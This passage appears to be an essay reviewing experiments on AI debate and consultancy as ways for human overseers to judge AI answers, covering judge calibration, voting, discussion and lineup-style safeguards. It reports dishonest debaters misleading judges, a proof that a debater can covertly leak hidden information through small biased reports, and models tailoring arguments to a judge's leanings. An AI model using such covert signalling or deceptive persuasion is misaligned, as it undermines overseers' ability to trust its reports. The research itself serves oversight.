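The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and their expected calibration error was 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after consultancies. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies, but above 90%, they were overconfident in both. In debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

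That overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. Always saying 50% would score −1 on the scale that Michael and colleagues used. Without the penalty for extra rounds, judges averaged about −0.8 in debates and −1.05 in consultancies. The consultancy judges therefore did slightly worse than someone who always said 50%, although they were right 74% of the time. If they had said 74% every time, they would have scored −0.83. Debate judges would also have done better, scoring −0.63, if they had said 84% every time.

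When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was less convincing than human consultants when defending a wrong answer, with judges still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and got better results from AI debaters. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. After debates the judges were underconfident. When they only read the debate transcript, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and covered 65% of the questions. The remaining judgments must have been right about 77% of the time, although the judges had less than 75% confidence in them.

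Those judges had weeks of practice, and the researchers had dropped nine of the original 30 for low agreement with the others or poor explanations. The debaters also had certified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. In the engineer's case, lines of code and test results that she can check would serve the same purpose.

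The same researchers made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model preferred. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Training tends to reward persuasiveness, so if this result holds more widely, it is a good reason to train with debate rather than consultancy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend, but this was an easy comparison for debate to win because half of those consultants had to defend a wrong answer. According to later papers that summarize the study, when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate helped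 little compared with letting the judge answer alone, and sometimes made the judge less accurate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues also tested consultancy. 68 judges completed 448 consultancy sessions, and 51 of them then judged the 448 debates described earlier.

| | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
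| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

In both protocols, judges started with scores worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Debate improved their scores to slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy made them much worse. Judges were overconfident after both. The doubts about how judges read the confidence scale make comparisons with 0.25 uncertain, but comparing the protocols with each other is safer because both used the same scale.

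Consultants changed many minds, but not reliably for the better. In the 223 sessions where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, the judge switched 133 times, and the new answer was right only 62 times. Judges dropped 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones in these sessions. Judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19 also became more confident when they stayed wrong, by 20% after consultancy and 10% after debate.

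Some of debate's advantage may come from the study's design. The debates came second, so the 51 judges had more practice, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their thoughtful engagement. Initial accuracy was similar in both sets of sessions, but careful people may still weigh arguments better.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the practice problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by giving each of 507 people only one session. The questions covered ten technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments. The table gives results for the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, and for the 80 who questioned a consultant.

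| | Right | Average confidence (0–100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 41.3% | 58 | 17 |
| After debate | 57.6% | 68 | 10 |
| Before consultancy | 51.3% | 57 | 6 |
| After consultancy | 48.8% | 73 | 25 |

The last column measures overconfidence only if people treated the scale as a probability. If they took 0 to mean a guess, they were even more overconfident than the column shows. Either way, consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

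After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. This is evidence against the possibility that the debate group, which started well below 50% accuracy, improved only because unlucky guessers guessed again. After consultancy, 16 of 39 wrong answers became right and 18 of 41 right answers became wrong, about what one would expect if the arguments carried no information about the truth.

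Judges' confidence after a debate helped to separate correct judgments from incorrect ones. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with people who later discussed their verdicts, judgments with confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time and made up 27.6% of cases. The rest must have been right about 56% of the time. An overseer could act sooner on the high-confidence judgments, but she should treat a stated confidence of 85 as at most a 75% chance of being right. Khan and colleagues' practised judges did far better at a lower threshold, so a company can't assume that either study's figure applies to its own overseers.

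### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest of any human protocol in the study, but the gain was only two groups.

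Most of this 19-point gain came from the debate rather than the voting. In the experiments that supplied the votes, each person was right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed figure.

The split of the votes can help to set the overseer's confidence. If judges err independently and each is right with probability p, then:

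odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^(difference in votes)

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a unanimous vote supports 77% confidence, and a two-to-one vote supports 60%, the same as a single judge. Judges who read the same misleading argument will share some errors, so 77% is probably too high for real panels.

Discussion raised confidence but not accuracy. People gave their own verdicts, then talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. A company that wants its overseers to talk should therefore collect their separate verdicts first and base its confidence on those.

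AI panels had similar trouble. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true belief about the subject and others with a false one, which kept accuracy near 50%. Requiring panels of three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often gave in to the majority. When they didn't have to agree, they gave in more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%).

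Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The judges also had different invented backgrounds, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds helped. But the improvement fits the earlier finding that copies of one model share most of their errors.

### When debate helps an AI judge

Single AI judges without planted beliefs had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models probably knew many of the answers already, so the debaters had little to teach them but could easily confuse them.

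Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a more precise explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The critic can agree, so neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, compared with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also checked less of the work when it had a critic, and merely summarized the critic's objections.

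Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest two things a company can check on cases with known answers before relying on debate: whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable. The engineer could therefore ask B for its best objection to A's answer and spend her hour testing it, for example by trying the login attack that B describes.

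Another experiment gives some support to the premise that lying is harder. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured which side four models favoured on moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate them. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended the side they favoured. But when a separate AI model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. An overseer who rewards clear writing could therefore favour the less sincere side.

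### Honest arguments with a second purpose

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still leave the judge with other beliefs that nobody has checked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. Many true arguments would show this, so the debater can choose ones that also suggest the bridge's maintenance was neglected.

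Their proof uses a formal version of debate in which one system reports a probability at each step of a long computation and its opponent challenges any report that is too inaccurate. The first system can shift every report by a small amount, Δ, in a direction that depends on an unrelated hidden fact. If Δ is small enough, no single report justifies a challenge, and the system wins about as often as an honest one. But the information it conveys about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the transcript reveals the fact.

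The remedy is to let the opponent also challenge the average error over many recent reports. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but leaves a steady bias in place. Averaging 100 reports lets the opponent catch a bias about a tenth as large as before, but the judge has more to check.

The theorem concerns how much a transcript can convey, not whether it misleads a human reader. Still, it limits what a calibration test on verdicts can show. If A proves that the login page is unsafe using only examples from one supplier's code, the engineer may start to distrust that supplier. She can't judge how confident to be about the supplier from her record on questions like the one about the login page, so she should treat the supplier's reliability as a new question.

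### Borrowing from police lineups

The five conditions that make eyewitness confidence informative suggest, by analogy, a procedure for judging AI systems. The debate experiments are relevant to parts of that procedure, but their designers were studying other questions.

**The engineer should not know which system wrote which answer.** Michael and colleagues hid the debaters' identities. They also released both speeches together, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write. Equal word limits would also help. So would having the systems write simultaneously, since the 2025 study of subjective questions found that AI judges favoured whoever spoke second.

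Hiding the systems' names also hides their track records, so the engineer should give one probability before she sees the names and another afterward.

Testers can estimate how often an overseer picks the wrong system by adding answers they know are wrong. Police lineups similarly include fillers, people known to be innocent, which helps expose witnesses who guess. If A and B disagree about where a fault lies in some code, testers could mix two invented answers with theirs. Suppose A or B is right in each of 100 such disputes, and the engineer judging them picks an invented answer 20 times. If her errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers, she has also picked the wrong system's answer about ten times, so about 70 of her 80 picks of a real system are right.

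That estimate is probably too optimistic if the wrong system is trying to deceive her, because its answer may be more convincing than the invented ones. Fillers also can't be used for yes-or-no questions, which need planted disputes instead.

**Judges should be warned that both systems may be wrong.** Two systems can easily name two wrong causes for a fault, whereas either "yes" or "no" must be right about the login page. In the experiments with human judges described here, one of the two answers was always right. If a judge is right in 70% of such disputes, but both systems are wrong in a fifth of real ones, her accuracy on real disputes falls to 56% unless she can answer "neither". The warning may also make judges miss a few right answers, as it does with witnesses at lineups.

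The session should not give the engineer hints about which answer to choose, just as the person running a police lineup should not know who the suspect is. The manager who hopes to ship the update should not present the two answers, and the instructions given to the engineer should not mention which system the company usually trusts.

Perhaps the debaters shouldn't see the judge's leanings either. Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's probabilities after each turn, which could help a dishonest debater aim its arguments. In the 2025 study, models choosing a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality over the one they had favoured themselves. But when Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges invented personalities, the judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew those personalities and 77.3% if they didn't, so the knowledge did not visibly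 reduce accuracy in that experiment.

The condition with the most support from the debate research is that judges record their confidence privately, before discussion or feedback, because discussion made Carro and colleagues' judges more confident without making them more accurate. Judges should record it after both sides have spoken, because Rahman and colleagues' judges had better Brier scores after debates than before them.

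The engineer also should not end the debate too soon. When judges in Michael and colleagues' study got a debate wrong, they had ended it after one round in a quarter of cases and immediately after changing sides in another 8%. A fixed number of rounds would prevent both. If server logs later change the engineer's mind, she should add a second probability and leave the first unchanged.

These precautions may remove distortions from the engineer's confidence, but they can't replace a witness's memory of the culprit. The closest substitute she has is evidence she can check herself.

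A company could test each precaution by randomly assigning disputes with known answers to sessions with and without it. Suppose a precaution raised the accuracy of high-confidence verdicts from 70% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need about 290 high-confidence verdicts with the precaution and 290 without it. If 28% of verdicts were high-confidence, as at the 85 threshold in Carro and colleagues' study, the company would need more than 1,000 judgments in each condition, and even more if the same few people made them all.
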